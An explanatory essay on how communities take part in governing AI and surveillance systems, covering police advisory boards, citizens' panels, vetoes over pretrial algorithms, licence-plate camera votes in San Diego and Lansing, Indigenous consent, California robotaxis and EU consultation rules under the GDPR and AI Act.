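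The boards that worked had some money and staff, and even a little helped with publicising meetings, setting agendas and taking notes. They also needed a charter setting out what the board could do and how the police had to respond to its suggestions. Members needed training in police policy and technology, preferably some from outsiders such as civil liberties groups. The study recommends recruiting people from heavily policed neighbourhoods who will say unwelcome things, and giving members fixed terms so that tired or absent ones can leave. Its first recommendation is to consider whether a place needs a board at all, since a survey or a temporary task force may do better. The rule about police responses is probably the most important of these, because without it a chief can ignore even a well-run board.

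Changing who appoints the members does not solve everything, because residents may see police appointees as partisan, while the police may think city officials' appointees are under politicians' control. Phoenix has 12 boards, organised by identity or affinity, including Hispanic, Sikh, refugee and disability boards, and the police choose all their members. *Phoenix advisory groups create 'conduits' for police-community relations* records that members told visitors they saw themselves as a check on the department and that careful selection made for productive conversations. Both may be true, but members chosen by the police are not the best judges of their own independence. A later investigation, summarised in NCJA's *Phoenix Chief's 12 Community Boards Lack Transparency*, found that the department releases virtually no information about what the boards do or whether their advice changes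 anything, so residents had very little basis for judging the boards' work.

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has a much stronger legal position, because the city council must consider its recommendation before approving surveillance technology. But the commission was still short-staffed. Pandey and Saxena report that nine volunteers with no full-time staff were trying to get information from city departments, and that a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the commission had requested.

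### A random panel or the worst affected?

Organisers of a citizens' panel send invitations at random and then choose among those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, income and so on. Members hear evidence, discuss it for some days and make recommendations. Meg Young, a researcher on technology governance, argues in *Participatory AI?* (2025) for starting instead with the people a system is most likely to harm. She accepts that these people do not represent everyone, but thinks they can suggest specific changes that will also protect everyone else. Random panels often work on abstract questions, such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots, which thousands of people considered in forums that Meta ran with Stanford. Young also warns that a panel may dilute the concerns of the people most affected with the opinions of people who have little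 at stake.

Arithmetic supports the worry about dilution. If a tenth of a city's adults claim a benefit, a random panel of 50 will have about five claimants. If the city has wrongly stopped payments to one adult in a hundred, there is a 60 per cent chance that the panel will include none of those adults. The panel would need about 300 members to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

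Partnership on AI agrees with Young on this point. In its guidance, it warns against assuming that representative samples are the gold standard for all public engagement. It advises organisers to seek out the people least likely to be invited, including those the law criminalises, because developers know least about how technology affects them. Simonson similarly argues in *Police Reform Through a Power Lens* that the usual idea of expertise often denies agency to the people who deal with the police most.

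There is still a good case for the lottery, because whoever decides who counts as most affected has usually already decided what the harm is. In Detroit, an organiser worried about surveillance would have invited different people from one worried about burglary. A lottery removes most of this choice. It also reaches people who would never come to a hearing, and its members are harder to capture because they have no seat to keep. ECNL and SocietyInside generally want to start with the most affected, but would involve the wider public when a technology affects a large share of citizens, challenges fundamental rights or could change the direction of policing or health care. Plate readers arguably meet all three conditions.

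Young's claim that helping the worst affected protects everyone is true of some changes, such as faster appeals. But people's interests can conflict. Keeping licence-plate records for a year instead of a month might help solve more burglaries, but it would also give immigration officers eleven more months of an undocumented driver's movements to search. It is essential to hear from both the driver and someone whose house was burgled.

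Organisers could resolve much of the dispute by separating two questions. The first is how the system goes wrong, which people who have experienced its failures can answer far better than a cross-section of the public. The second is whether the benefits justify the harm that remains. The people who would suffer that harm have an interest in the answer, but so do the police and taxpayers, so it helps to have a panel that none of them chose. A city could therefore ask people who have been through a wrongful review to describe the harms and question officials, then have a randomly selected panel, with extra seats for claimants, weigh the evidence. The extra seats make the panel less representative of the city, and the organisers should say so.

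Organisers can find people with experience through appeals, advice charities or advertisements. Partnership on AI observes that it is easy to advertise for people with a certain identity but hard to verify it without breaking the law or invading their privacy. One person's experience may also be a poor guide to the rest of the group's. A single claimant at a table with eleven officials will end up answering for all claimants, and the officials can easily dismiss what that person says as unusual. If there are three or four claimants in different circumstances, they can disagree in front of the officials, who then learn that claimants don't all share one view.

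### When the community disagrees

People can disagree about who belongs to a community in the first place. *Community Control Over Police* discusses a proposal by Adams and Rameau for civilian boards to run local police forces. Under the proposal, the boards would admit an area's residents but not its landlords or business owners. The commentary accepts Adams and Rameau's reasons but still expresses reservations about leaving those people out. It also points out that local ideas of a community's boundaries keep changing, and that officials could gerrymander police districts just as they do political ones.

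Even when people agree on who belongs to a group, its members may describe it differently. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any supposedly accurate description of a culture involves choosing among its members' accounts, and that participatory methods can still reduce their disagreement to a single position. Averaging is especially likely to do this. Suppose a city asks 20 claimants how much notice they want before a benefit review. Ten say 10 days because the waiting frightens them. The other ten say 50 days because they need an interpreter and an appointment at an advice centre. The average, 30 days, is too long for the first group and too short for the second. If the city reports both answers with the reasons, somebody may notice that it could let each claimant choose.

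Partnership on AI says that a group whose members disagree is still a community, and advises treating the disagreement as a reason to ask more questions. The advice is sound but doesn't help when the city has asked its questions and still has to choose. A majority vote is fine when the losing side loses little, such as when choosing where to meet or how to word a letter. It is much less fair when one option puts a few people's homes at risk. ECNL and SocietyInside warn that adding up votes on design options can let influential groups drown out marginalised ones. Ranking the responses by urgency gives more detail, but the developer still controls which ones it acts on. The two organisations suggest that participants help design any weighting.

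Reserved seats can protect a minority, as can the right to publish its own report beside the main one. For the gravest harms, a proposal might need a majority among the people at risk as well as in the whole group. Such a strong protection should be rare, because if every faction can block every proposal, the existing system stays in place. A reasonable rule would tie it to how severe and reversible the harm is, and the group should agree on the rule before anyone knows who will be in the minority.

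Reports of disagreement should include numbers, reasons and who was missing. They also need some care when the group is small. If two of a panel's 20 members are refugees, their neighbours and the benefits office can tell exactly who complained from a line saying that "the refugees objected".

### Pay, timing and safety

The method of selection makes little difference if the people selected can't attend. ECNL and SocietyInside say organisers should pay for people's time, travel and childcare, and should pay charities as well as individuals. The University of Washington Health Promotion Research Center's *CAB Development Guide*, written for boards that advise researchers, suggests $25 an hour and between 6 and 20 members. At that rate, twelve people who each give four hours a month cost $14,400 a year, which is under 1 per cent of what Oakland's council approved for cameras. *AI Alignment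 Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes that contracts, procurement rules or regulation guarantee paid community bodies for high-risk systems. A fee may count as income and reduce a claimant's benefits, so organisers need to check this before they offer one.

The time of day affects who can attend a consultation. Los Angeles held its listening session on a weekday afternoon, when many people who drive for a living are still driving. The stage of the project matters too. ECNL tried its framework with the social media platform Discord in 2023 and 2024, on models that detect abuse and harassment, and concluded that joining at the ideas stage let it influence several products. This is ECNL's account of its own work, but it also says that people consulted so early have little concrete to respond to. Few claimants could say much about "a risk model", but most could say a great deal about a draft of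 the letter it would send them, so it makes sense to consult them at the ideas stage and again when there is a draft.

Translation has to cover the discussion as well as the leaflets. ECNL and SocietyInside add that facilitators may respond more readily to people who share their race or language, and an interpreter alone won't fix that. When Amsterdam tried the framework on "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces, some residents found WhatsApp and email easier than the city's existing channels.

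WhatsApp is less suitable for people with something to fear, because a group chat can show each member's phone number to the others. The framework asks organisers to plan for participants' physical and psychological safety, and names migrants, refugees, activists, political dissidents and journalists among those most at risk. An undocumented resident driving to a hearing about licence plate readers may pass several on the way, then find a sign-in sheet at the door and a police officer in the front row. Benefit claimants face milder pressure when the office that pays them asks for honest criticism. Partnership on AI calls such pressure coercive even when nobody intends it, because people may feel they have to approve of whatever the organiser suggests.

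The safest approach is to collect very little personal information. A charity that people already trust can hold the meeting, pay the participants and pass on what they said without names, so the city has no list of participants that anyone could demand. Partnership on AI also asks whether participants can withdraw their contributions afterwards, whether they must sign non-disclosure agreements, and whether a policy against retaliation protects them if they speak publicly. These conditions matter more to someone who could lose a home or face deportation than to a professional advocate.

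When participants are anonymous, nobody outside the room can check who spoke or whether the charity reported them fairly. The charity can partly remedy this by reading its summary back to the participants before sending it, and by letting an independent observer whom they accept sit in. People also tire of telling the same painful story to one organisation after another. After years of campaigning against facial recognition in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Before inviting people to speak, organisers should read what others in the same position have already said.

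## When should a community be able to refuse an AI system?

Suppose an American county wants to buy a pretrial algorithm, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A judge sees the score before deciding whether the defendant waits at home or in jail. If the county only has to consult former prisoners, it can buy the program even if they object at a hearing, but if it needs their authorisation, their objection stops the purchase.

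### The case for a veto

The most obvious reason to give a community the power to refuse an AI system is coercion. A defendant cannot decline a risk score, and a high score may lead to jail. The all-subjected principle holds that people bound by a decision should have a say in it. Few decisions bind a person more tightly than being jailed, so a defendant's claim to a say is as strong as anyone's.

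The harm is also hard to undo. Someone held in jail for three weeks can lose their job and flat, and an acquittal restores neither. Consultation often corrects mistakes late, because officials adjust the system after hearing complaints, which helps later defendants but not those who complained. Defendants also cannot take their case to a different court. A veto at least lets a community refuse a system that its members cannot avoid individually.

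The institution's record also matters. In 2021, American state and federal prisons held 1,186 of every 100,000 Black adults, compared with 222 of every 100,000 white people, according to Boston University's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Reduce Bias in Criminal Justice*. People with that history have little reason to trust the same institutions to weigh their comments fairly.

None of these reasons is enough on its own to justify a right to refuse. Taxation, for example, is coercive, but hardly anyone thinks a group of taxpayers should be able to refuse it. The case for refusal is strongest where all the reasons apply, as they do at a bail hearing.

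Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor at Boston University, has applied the argument to criminal justice. Okidegbe's 2020 speech *When They Hear Us* proposed commissions that would write the formula for every algorithm the system uses. Technical experts would sit on them with people from the most affected communities who had direct experience of the system, such as former prisoners and victims of crime. These community members would control a "harm reduction" part of the formula, which would count reasons against locking someone up, such as the defendant being the main carer of a young child. Existing tools estimate the risk a defendant poses but do not account for the effect of detention on the family.

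*The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?* (Okidegbe, 2022) calls for shifting power over pretrial algorithms to the communities they affect, through commissions. According to Jessica Eaglin's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, these commissions would make the key decisions on adopting, running and overseeing the tools. They would in effect have a veto, because they could decide against adopting a tool. Okidegbe objects that focus groups, public hearings and appointed citizen boards can comment on a tool but have no power over whether to have one. They may also make the tool look legitimate.

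Okidegbe expects resistance from almost every side. Some critics will see lay commissioners as the kind of populism that risk scores were meant to restrain. Reformers may worry about accuracy, and judges may not want a tool that residents helped to build. Some people in the affected communities may object that any risk score conflicts with judging each defendant individually. Jotwell's review concludes that if so many people would reject real community power, pretrial algorithms are incompatible with racial justice. But this follows only if their objections are bad, and a judge who worries about accuracy may be thinking of the defendants whom an inaccurate score would send to jail.

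Judges are biased too, so a flawed algorithm might still be an improvement. Okidegbe replies that current algorithms reproduce the same biases while appearing objective, which makes the results harder to contest. That is a good reason for caution, but a county that refuses the algorithm still has to hold bail hearings, and if using the algorithm would have led to more releases, refusing it keeps some people in jail. A commission with a veto would need an estimate of how many people the county would detain with and without the algorithm.

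Similar demands have come from outside the courts. In *Who am I to decide when algorithms should make important decisions?*, Whittaker defends a "right to refuse". The examples include British students who protested against a grading algorithm and parents and teachers who opposed a school district's purchases in Lockport, New York. *The Institutional Design of Community Control* (Rahman and Simonson, 2020) describes movements that want residents to exercise power over police, infrastructure and schools. Bloch-Wehba (2022) observes in *Algorithmic Governance from the Bottom Up* that the dominant ways of regulating government technology still favour private firms and elite institutions.

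### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in the governance of AI. One of his five objections is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy. As Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) explain in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Himmelreich holds that any one of three conditions creates a need for democratic legitimacy, including coercion and a pervasive effect on people's lives. But an AI system always works within some institution, such as a court, and on his view the power belongs to the institution.

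Himmelreich argues that participation is often redundant, because courts and police forces are already part of a democratic government. It also takes a lot of resources, and the people with the strongest complaints tend to have the least time, money and freedom to organise. He calls participation morally myopic, meaning that the public will overlook some moral problems and create others. Finally, he argues that it is the wrong response to the injustices that led people to ask for it. If a county jails too many poor defendants, for instance, it may do better to change its bail law than to consult them about an algorithm. Himmelreich would instead make the administration and the executive more democratic.

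Wielinga and Buijsman use Himmelreich's own conditions to argue against his conclusion. Fraud detection and predictive policing are coercive, so by those conditions they need democratic legitimacy. Existing institutions do not always provide it. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have developed such systems without any policy choice by elected politicians. Whether participation is redundant therefore depends on whether an elected body made the decision.

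Wielinga and Buijsman also concede that if an elected government ordered the system, the system would not dominate citizens in their sense, although it could still oppress groups whose views nobody had properly heard. Their argument therefore supports a vote by the council more directly than a veto for the people affected. Himmelreich might well accept a council vote too, because it is one way to make the executive more democratic.

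The objection about resources is harder to dismiss. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, but they admit that some people who are too ill to work will also be too ill to take part. They add that a community member on a committee may end up serving the system's owner by helping the product reach the market more smoothly. A power to refuse could help with both problems. People could ignore most of the systems a city buys and save their effort for the few that frighten them, and the owner could not take their advice and then go ahead if they refused. Somebody would still have to read the documents to know which systems to oppose.

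An experiment by Lee and colleagues in 2019, which Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, suggests that people value this kind of power even when they don't use it. An algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Letting them try out alternatives, discuss them and override the algorithm made the division seem fairer, while explaining the rules did not, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. People may like having control, or they may have found by trying the alternatives that the original division was already the best available. The participants also had far less to lose than a defendant at a bail hearing.

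In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

### Holdouts, lost benefits, expertise and speed

Vetoes become more obstructive as more groups hold them. If ten neighbourhood groups each hold a veto, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a good system, the chance that all ten approve is only 35 per cent. If six votes out of ten are enough, the chance of approval is over 99 per cent. Separate vetoes also encourage holdouts, because the last group to agree can demand a new playground in return for its approval, regardless of how the system would affect it. Both problems shrink if one body holds the veto, decides by majority and has to give reasons that concern the system's effects,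 although a minority within that body can then be outvoted.

Refusing a system also denies its benefits to people who wanted it. In Los Angeles, for example, alerts from licence plate readers helped police recover stolen cars, which presumably benefited the owners. Supporters of a veto can answer that refusing leaves everyone where they already were, whereas going ahead imposes a new risk on people who did not agree to it. This argument is persuasive when the present arrangement is tolerable, but much less so when patients wait months for a scan result because their hospital has too few radiologists. Whoever holds a veto should have to hear from the people who would lose out if it were used.

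Residents often can't judge an algorithm's code, but some of the most important choices about it are not technical. Suppose a pretrial algorithm scores 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and police would later rearrest 500 from the first and 200 from the second, perhaps because they patrol the first more heavily. In both neighbourhoods, the algorithm flags 60 per cent of the people whom police would rearrest, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 500 people in the first neighbourhood, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 80 of them wrongly. Among people whom police would not rearrest, it flags 40 per cent in the first neighbourhood (200 out of 500) but only 10 per cent in the second (80 out of 800).

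The algorithm's developer can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both places, even though innocent people in the first neighbourhood are four times as likely to get one. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score cannot equalise all of these rates at once, and statistical training does not teach anyone which of them ought to be equal. This dispute has already arisen in the courts. Boston University describes a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that one widely used tool wrongly labelled Black people as high risk about twice as often as white people. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Experts should explain such a choice, but it is reasonable for the people who will live with it to have a large part in making it.

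Waiting for authorisation sometimes does harm. A police force looking for a kidnapped child cannot wait two months for a hearing. The usual solution is to allow emergency use, require a report afterwards and set an early expiry date for the permission. For software updates, it makes more sense to authorise specific uses and require another vote when a use changes or when tests show that an update has substantially changed who is affected by its errors. A council that has to vote on every new version will soon approve them without reading, while a single vote would let the developer add face recognition to a camera that the council approved for reading number plates.

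### When a hearing is enough

These arguments suggest some features to look for before deciding how much power a community needs.

| Feature | Consultation is probably enough | Authorisation is probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| Force | People can ignore the output | The output can lead to arrest, detention or loss of income |
| Repair | An appeal puts people back where they were | The loss remains after a successful appeal |
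| Exit | Another service is available at little cost | People can avoid the system only by giving up something essential |
| Record | The institution has acted on earlier complaints | The institution has repeatedly harmed the same group |
| Cost of refusing | Others would lose urgent care or safety | The present arrangement is tolerable while people argue |

A library chatbot that recommends novels belongs mostly in the middle column, even though refusing it would do little harm, and the pretrial algorithm belongs mostly in the right column. Many systems have features from both columns. For these, the first two features should count most, because a mistake that takes away someone's liberty or home is worse than one that wastes an afternoon.

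Where a system can treat people one at a time, individual refusal is often better than a collective veto. A hospital can let patients who distrust diagnostic software ask for a human radiologist without denying the software to everyone else. This works only if the alternative is real, and an extra four-month wait for a human leaves a patient with little choice. Individual refusal isn't possible with a licence plate reader, because the camera has to photograph a car before the system can check whether the driver has objected.

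A community can also approve a system for a limited time and keep the power to refuse it later. A council that approves a police camera system for one year, in two districts, can look at the results before it decides whether to extend it. But by then the police will have trained their staff and the company will have installed its cameras, which makes stopping feel like a loss. The council should therefore write down at the start what results would end the trial.

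### Surveillance ordinances

The best-established model in the United States is Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners launched in 2016. More than twenty cities and counties have passed ordinances similar to the campaign's model law, though the details vary. Under the model law, a police department that wants licence plate readers must get the elected council's permission before it applies for funds, buys the cameras or borrows them. It needs permission again before it uses existing equipment in a new way.

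The department publishes an impact report and a proposed policy with its request. The report covers what the technology does, where the police will put it, what it costs and how it might affect civil rights, including the rights of particular groups. The policy sets out who may search the data, how long the police will keep it and who else will receive it. Residents can read both before a public hearing. The council then votes. Under the model law, it may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil liberties.

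If the council agrees, the department must report every year on how it used the technology, whom it shared data with, what complaints it received and whether anyone broke the rules. The council uses the report to decide whether to let the use continue, demand changes or stop it. In some cities an advisory board reviews the documents first, but the council makes the decision.

San Diego's version is its Trust Ordinance. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a report by the local public broadcaster KPBS, shows how the annual review worked there. The council approved the plate readers in 2023 and several times afterwards, and a majority still voted to keep them in mid-2026. In September the local branch of the ACLU's foundation sued the city and its police over the cameras. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had repeatedly supported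 the cameras, said many people feared that immigration officers were using them in their crackdown. A council committee voted that month to end the contract.

On Thursday 12 November, news broke that the police had allegedly used the system to track one of their officers and a civilian allegedly in a relationship with that officer. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, withdrew support and called for a suspension and an audit. The council's president moved the annual review forward from December, and on Monday 16 November the council voted unanimously to end the programme. The mayor, Todd Gloria, promised to turn the cameras off within 24 hours. The vote also covered 500 cameras in streetlights, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) attributes the decision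 to growing concern about privacy and police abuse.

The council voted four days after the news, which partly answers the objection about speed. It already had a review on its calendar, so its members could act while people were still angry. But the cameras had passed the same procedure several times. Gloria said the city had some of the strongest safeguards in the country, and that these were not enough once the programme had lost public trust. The ordinance gave the council an occasion to refuse, but members voted to do so because of the lawsuit, the fear of immigration raids and the alleged misuse.

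The result also depended on what would happen if nobody had enough votes. Bowen (2026) reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* that the committee's decision needed the full council's approval and that the mayor could veto it. Gloria, the mayor, supported the cameras at that point and said that limiting them meant "making life easier for criminals". According to PANA, Campillo's change of mind created a possible 6–3 majority, large enough to override a veto. Before that, five of the nine council members opposed the programme, enough to vote to cancel it but not to override the mayor. If permission had instead expired each year unless a majority renewed it, the same five could have ended the programme by voting no. A city that wants its council to be able to refuse a system in practice should make permission expire.

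Lansing, Michigan, held its own vote on 24 August 2026, on a resolution calling on the city administration and police to end their contracts for Flock cameras. *DeFlock Lansing coalition wins vote on removing police spy cameras* (Newman, 2026) describes a meeting of more than three hours at which over 50 residents spoke against the city's 26 cameras and one person defended them. Speakers worried about officers stalking former partners, weak security and thin evidence that the cameras solve crimes. The account appeared in People's World, a left-wing newspaper, and openly sides with the cameras' opponents. The resolution was worded as a request, which is weaker than withholding a permission the police need.

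Much of the argument in Lansing was about what the system did. The police chief, Robert Backus, said the city had opted out of sharing its data in 2024. Ryan Kost, the councillor who had introduced the resolution, had a 2025 record from a North Carolina police department that listed Lansing's data as open to search. Kost had also filed public-records requests around the country and found a 2025 hit on his own licence plate from a county in Kansas. Backus repeated that sharing had ended and suggested that Flock might be responsible. Another councillor, Deyanira Nevarez Martinez, said the cameras were disproportionately in communities of colour, and Backus replied that the police put them where traffic is heaviest. Both statements could be true if the busiest roads run through those neighbourhoods.

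A councillor should not have to write to police departments in other states to find out where the city's data goes. An annual report with a complete list of outside searches would have settled much of this before the meeting, if someone other than the police had checked it. Residents had three minutes each to speak, while the police chief, who was not on the published agenda, had no time limit. A fair hearing would give opponents time for a full reply.

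Surveillance ordinances also generally bind only the city's own departments. A homeowners' association can put up a camera on private land, and a federal agency can bring its own. The council can control whether its police use the data, but it may have no power to remove the cameras.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim because they have their own governments and a right to self-determination. Article 19 of the United Nations General Assembly's 2007 declaration on their rights obliges states to "consult and cooperate in good faith" with the peoples concerned through "their own representative institutions". States must seek "their free, prior and informed consent" before they adopt or carry out "legislative or administrative measures that may affect them".

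Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to decide their own priorities for developing and using their lands and territories. States must seek their free and informed consent before approving "any project affecting their lands or territories and other resources", particularly projects involving minerals or water. States must also provide fair redress for such projects and reduce the harm they do.

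Lawyers disagree about whether this is a veto. Those who think it isn't point to the words "in order to obtain" in both articles, since a state that negotiates honestly and fails has still tried to obtain consent. They also point to plain prohibitions elsewhere, such as Article 10's rule that no relocation may take place without consent. If the drafters had wanted the same rule for every law and project, they could have used the same words.

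Supporters of a right to refuse argue that consent means little if the other side can go ahead without it. Someone who asks to borrow a car, is told no and takes it anyway has not respected the owner's consent, however politely they asked. On this reading, the duty to consult in good faith assumes that the answer may be no. Many Indigenous advocates also dislike the word "veto", because it suggests that the state has the right to decide and they are blocking it, when the land was theirs to begin with.

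James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009, writing that Article 19 does not confer a general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent. In some cases the presumption becomes a prohibition. In 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had similarly required consent for large projects with a major impact on the territory of the Saramaka people of Suriname. This sliding scale is probably the most useful part of the debate for other communities, because the power to refuse grows with the severity of the harm.

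Much government use of AI seems to fall under Article 19. If a state introduces a risk score for child-protection cases and many of the families are Indigenous, the score is an administrative measure that affects them, so the state would have to consult their own institutions before adopting it. A panel of individuals picked by the developer would not be enough. Article 32 would apply to an AI system that directs mining exploration on Indigenous land. For language recordings, songs and traditional knowledge, the closest provision is Article 31, under which Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage.

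Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has used control over data in this way. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to read phrases aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It shares the data under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and allows only uses that benefit Māori people. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy the recordings. People at Te Hiku later objected that OpenAI had trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on Māori audio from the web without such permission.

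A community can refuse to hand over an archive that it holds, but it has much less power over copies that are already online. Prior consent is especially important because a community asked after training has little power to refuse. A developer can delete a recording from a dataset in seconds, but removing its influence from a finished model is difficult, and often the only sure way is to retrain the model.

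### Robotaxis in California

A city may be unable to refuse an AI system because a higher level of government has already approved it. In California, a company needs permits from two state agencies to run driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The cities where the cars drive can comment, but the company doesn't need their permission.

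In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. The city's transport agencies and fire chief had objected. The fire department had recorded about 55 occasions that year when robotaxis got in the way of its crews. A week after the vote a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. In October a human driver knocked a woman into the path of another Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. The state acted only after a serious injury and the kind of trouble with emergency vehicles that the city had warned about.

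The case for state control is still fairly strong. The San Francisco Bay Area has about a hundred towns and cities, and if each could refuse, one small town might cut a route between two large ones. Robotaxis also help people who have no vote in the city, and some blind people value travelling without depending on a driver. The cars may also save lives. Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is even roughly right, refusing the cars would mean more injuries.

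Pedestrians in San Francisco cannot avoid Waymo's driverless cars, and city crews have to deal with the cars when they stop in the wrong place. In December 2025 a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions before the company paused its service. Average performance over millions of miles is little guide to how the cars will behave in a power cut like that.

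San Francisco politicians have kept asking for more control. A state bill that would have let cities regulate robotaxis failed in 2024. In November 2025, after a Waymo car killed a much-loved neighbourhood cat, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called on the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. California has given local authorities narrower powers. Under a 2024 law, police have been able since July 2026 to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and emergency services can tell companies to keep their cars away from an incident. These powers address several of the fire chief's complaints without letting a city ban the cars. It would be sensible to also let cities demand a state review when interference passes an agreed number of incidents, with an answer due in weeks.

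The city does have a veto at its airport, which it owns. Waymo needed the airport's permission to pick up passengers there, and in September 2025 it accepted a permit that required it to test in stages before carrying the public.

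## What consultation does the law require?

San Diego's ordinance requires the police to ask an elected council before they use a surveillance tool. Most laws about AI require only an impact assessment, which is a documented study, usually made before use, of whom a system may harm and what its deployer will do about it. The organisation that writes the assessment can gather material by talking to the people at risk, but it normally decides whom to ask, and often whether to ask anyone.

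The invented city wants a model to pick out housing benefit claims for review. If it were in the European Union, two laws would apply to it, one about personal data and one about AI.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires the city to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Profiling claimants to help decide whose payments to stop would almost certainly require one. Under Article 35(9), the city must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it uses (the "data subjects") or their representatives.

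The same article protects commercial and public interests and the security of the processing, so the city could argue that describing the model to claimants would help fraudsters evade it. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities limit this exception slightly by saying that an organisation should record its reasons if it consults nobody or goes against what people told it. But the guidelines also accept a simple survey, which Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted stakeholder participation in AI and data governance*, call "wholly disappointing and inadequate".

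A breach of Article 35 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is more. But a city that has recorded a plausible reason for not consulting has probably complied, and regulators do not review every assessment. The duty also covers only data subjects. These include a landlord named in the claim file, but may not include a claimant's daughter who spends every Sunday on the forms, because she may not appear in the data.

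### The AI Act's rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The list includes systems for welfare, policing, education and border control. The requirement also covers lenders that use AI to score people's credit and companies that use it to price life and health insurance.

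The deployer has to describe the categories of people the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This requirement covers more people than the GDPR does. The city would have to consider carers, and perhaps families who lose their homes and move to the next town.

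The city would not have to speak to any claimants when describing the risks to them. Consultation appears only in recital 96, part of the explanatory preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duty. According to the recital, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil-society organisations.

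After finishing the assessment, the deployer must send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. Most public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but police and migration agencies are exempt. The Act's standard fines for companies, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, do not cover Article 27, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends mainly on national law. Each country also decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Article 27 does not require consultation, so nobody can be punished under it for failing to consult.

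### What the omnibus changed

In November 2025, before Article 27 began to apply, the European Commission proposed amending the Act through a package known as the AI omnibus. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*), six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start.

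The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces two paragraphs of Article 27. The first concerns overlap with the GDPR. The original wording, preserved in a copy by springlex (2024), required the rights assessment to "complement" any data protection assessment that already met one of the obligations. The deployer may now instead refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. The second paragraph provides for a template questionnaire from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The template must now leave room for those cross-references where relevant.

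The omnibus did not change the rest of the article, so the same deployers must still assess the same matters and report the results. It neither added nor removed a duty to consult.

The larger change is that Article 27 will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the delay means that it can apply to more systems. If the city starts using its model in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to complete the assessment, whereas if it waits until January 2028, it must complete the assessment first. A private lender that starts in November 2027 may never have to do an assessment, unless its system's design changes significantly.

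The Commission argued for delay because the technical standards that developers need to comply were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was proving more expensive than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing written for the European Parliament before the deal, reports the Commission's estimate that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including between €68 million and €204 million from the later dates. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The cross-references are presumably meant to spare people from writing the same thing twice, but this is an inference, since Niestadt's list of the main proposed changes does not mention Article 27 and the final regulation's preamble gives no reason for amending it.

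The argument about standards is persuasive for developers, who could otherwise spend heavily to meet requirements that a later standard interprets differently. It is weaker for Article 27, because a city can list the people its model may harm, or ask an advice charity what usually goes wrong, without a European standard. The city does need information from the developer, such as error rates, and an authority to receive the results, so there was some reason to move all the dates together. But the part of the assessment that depends on talking to people could have started on time.

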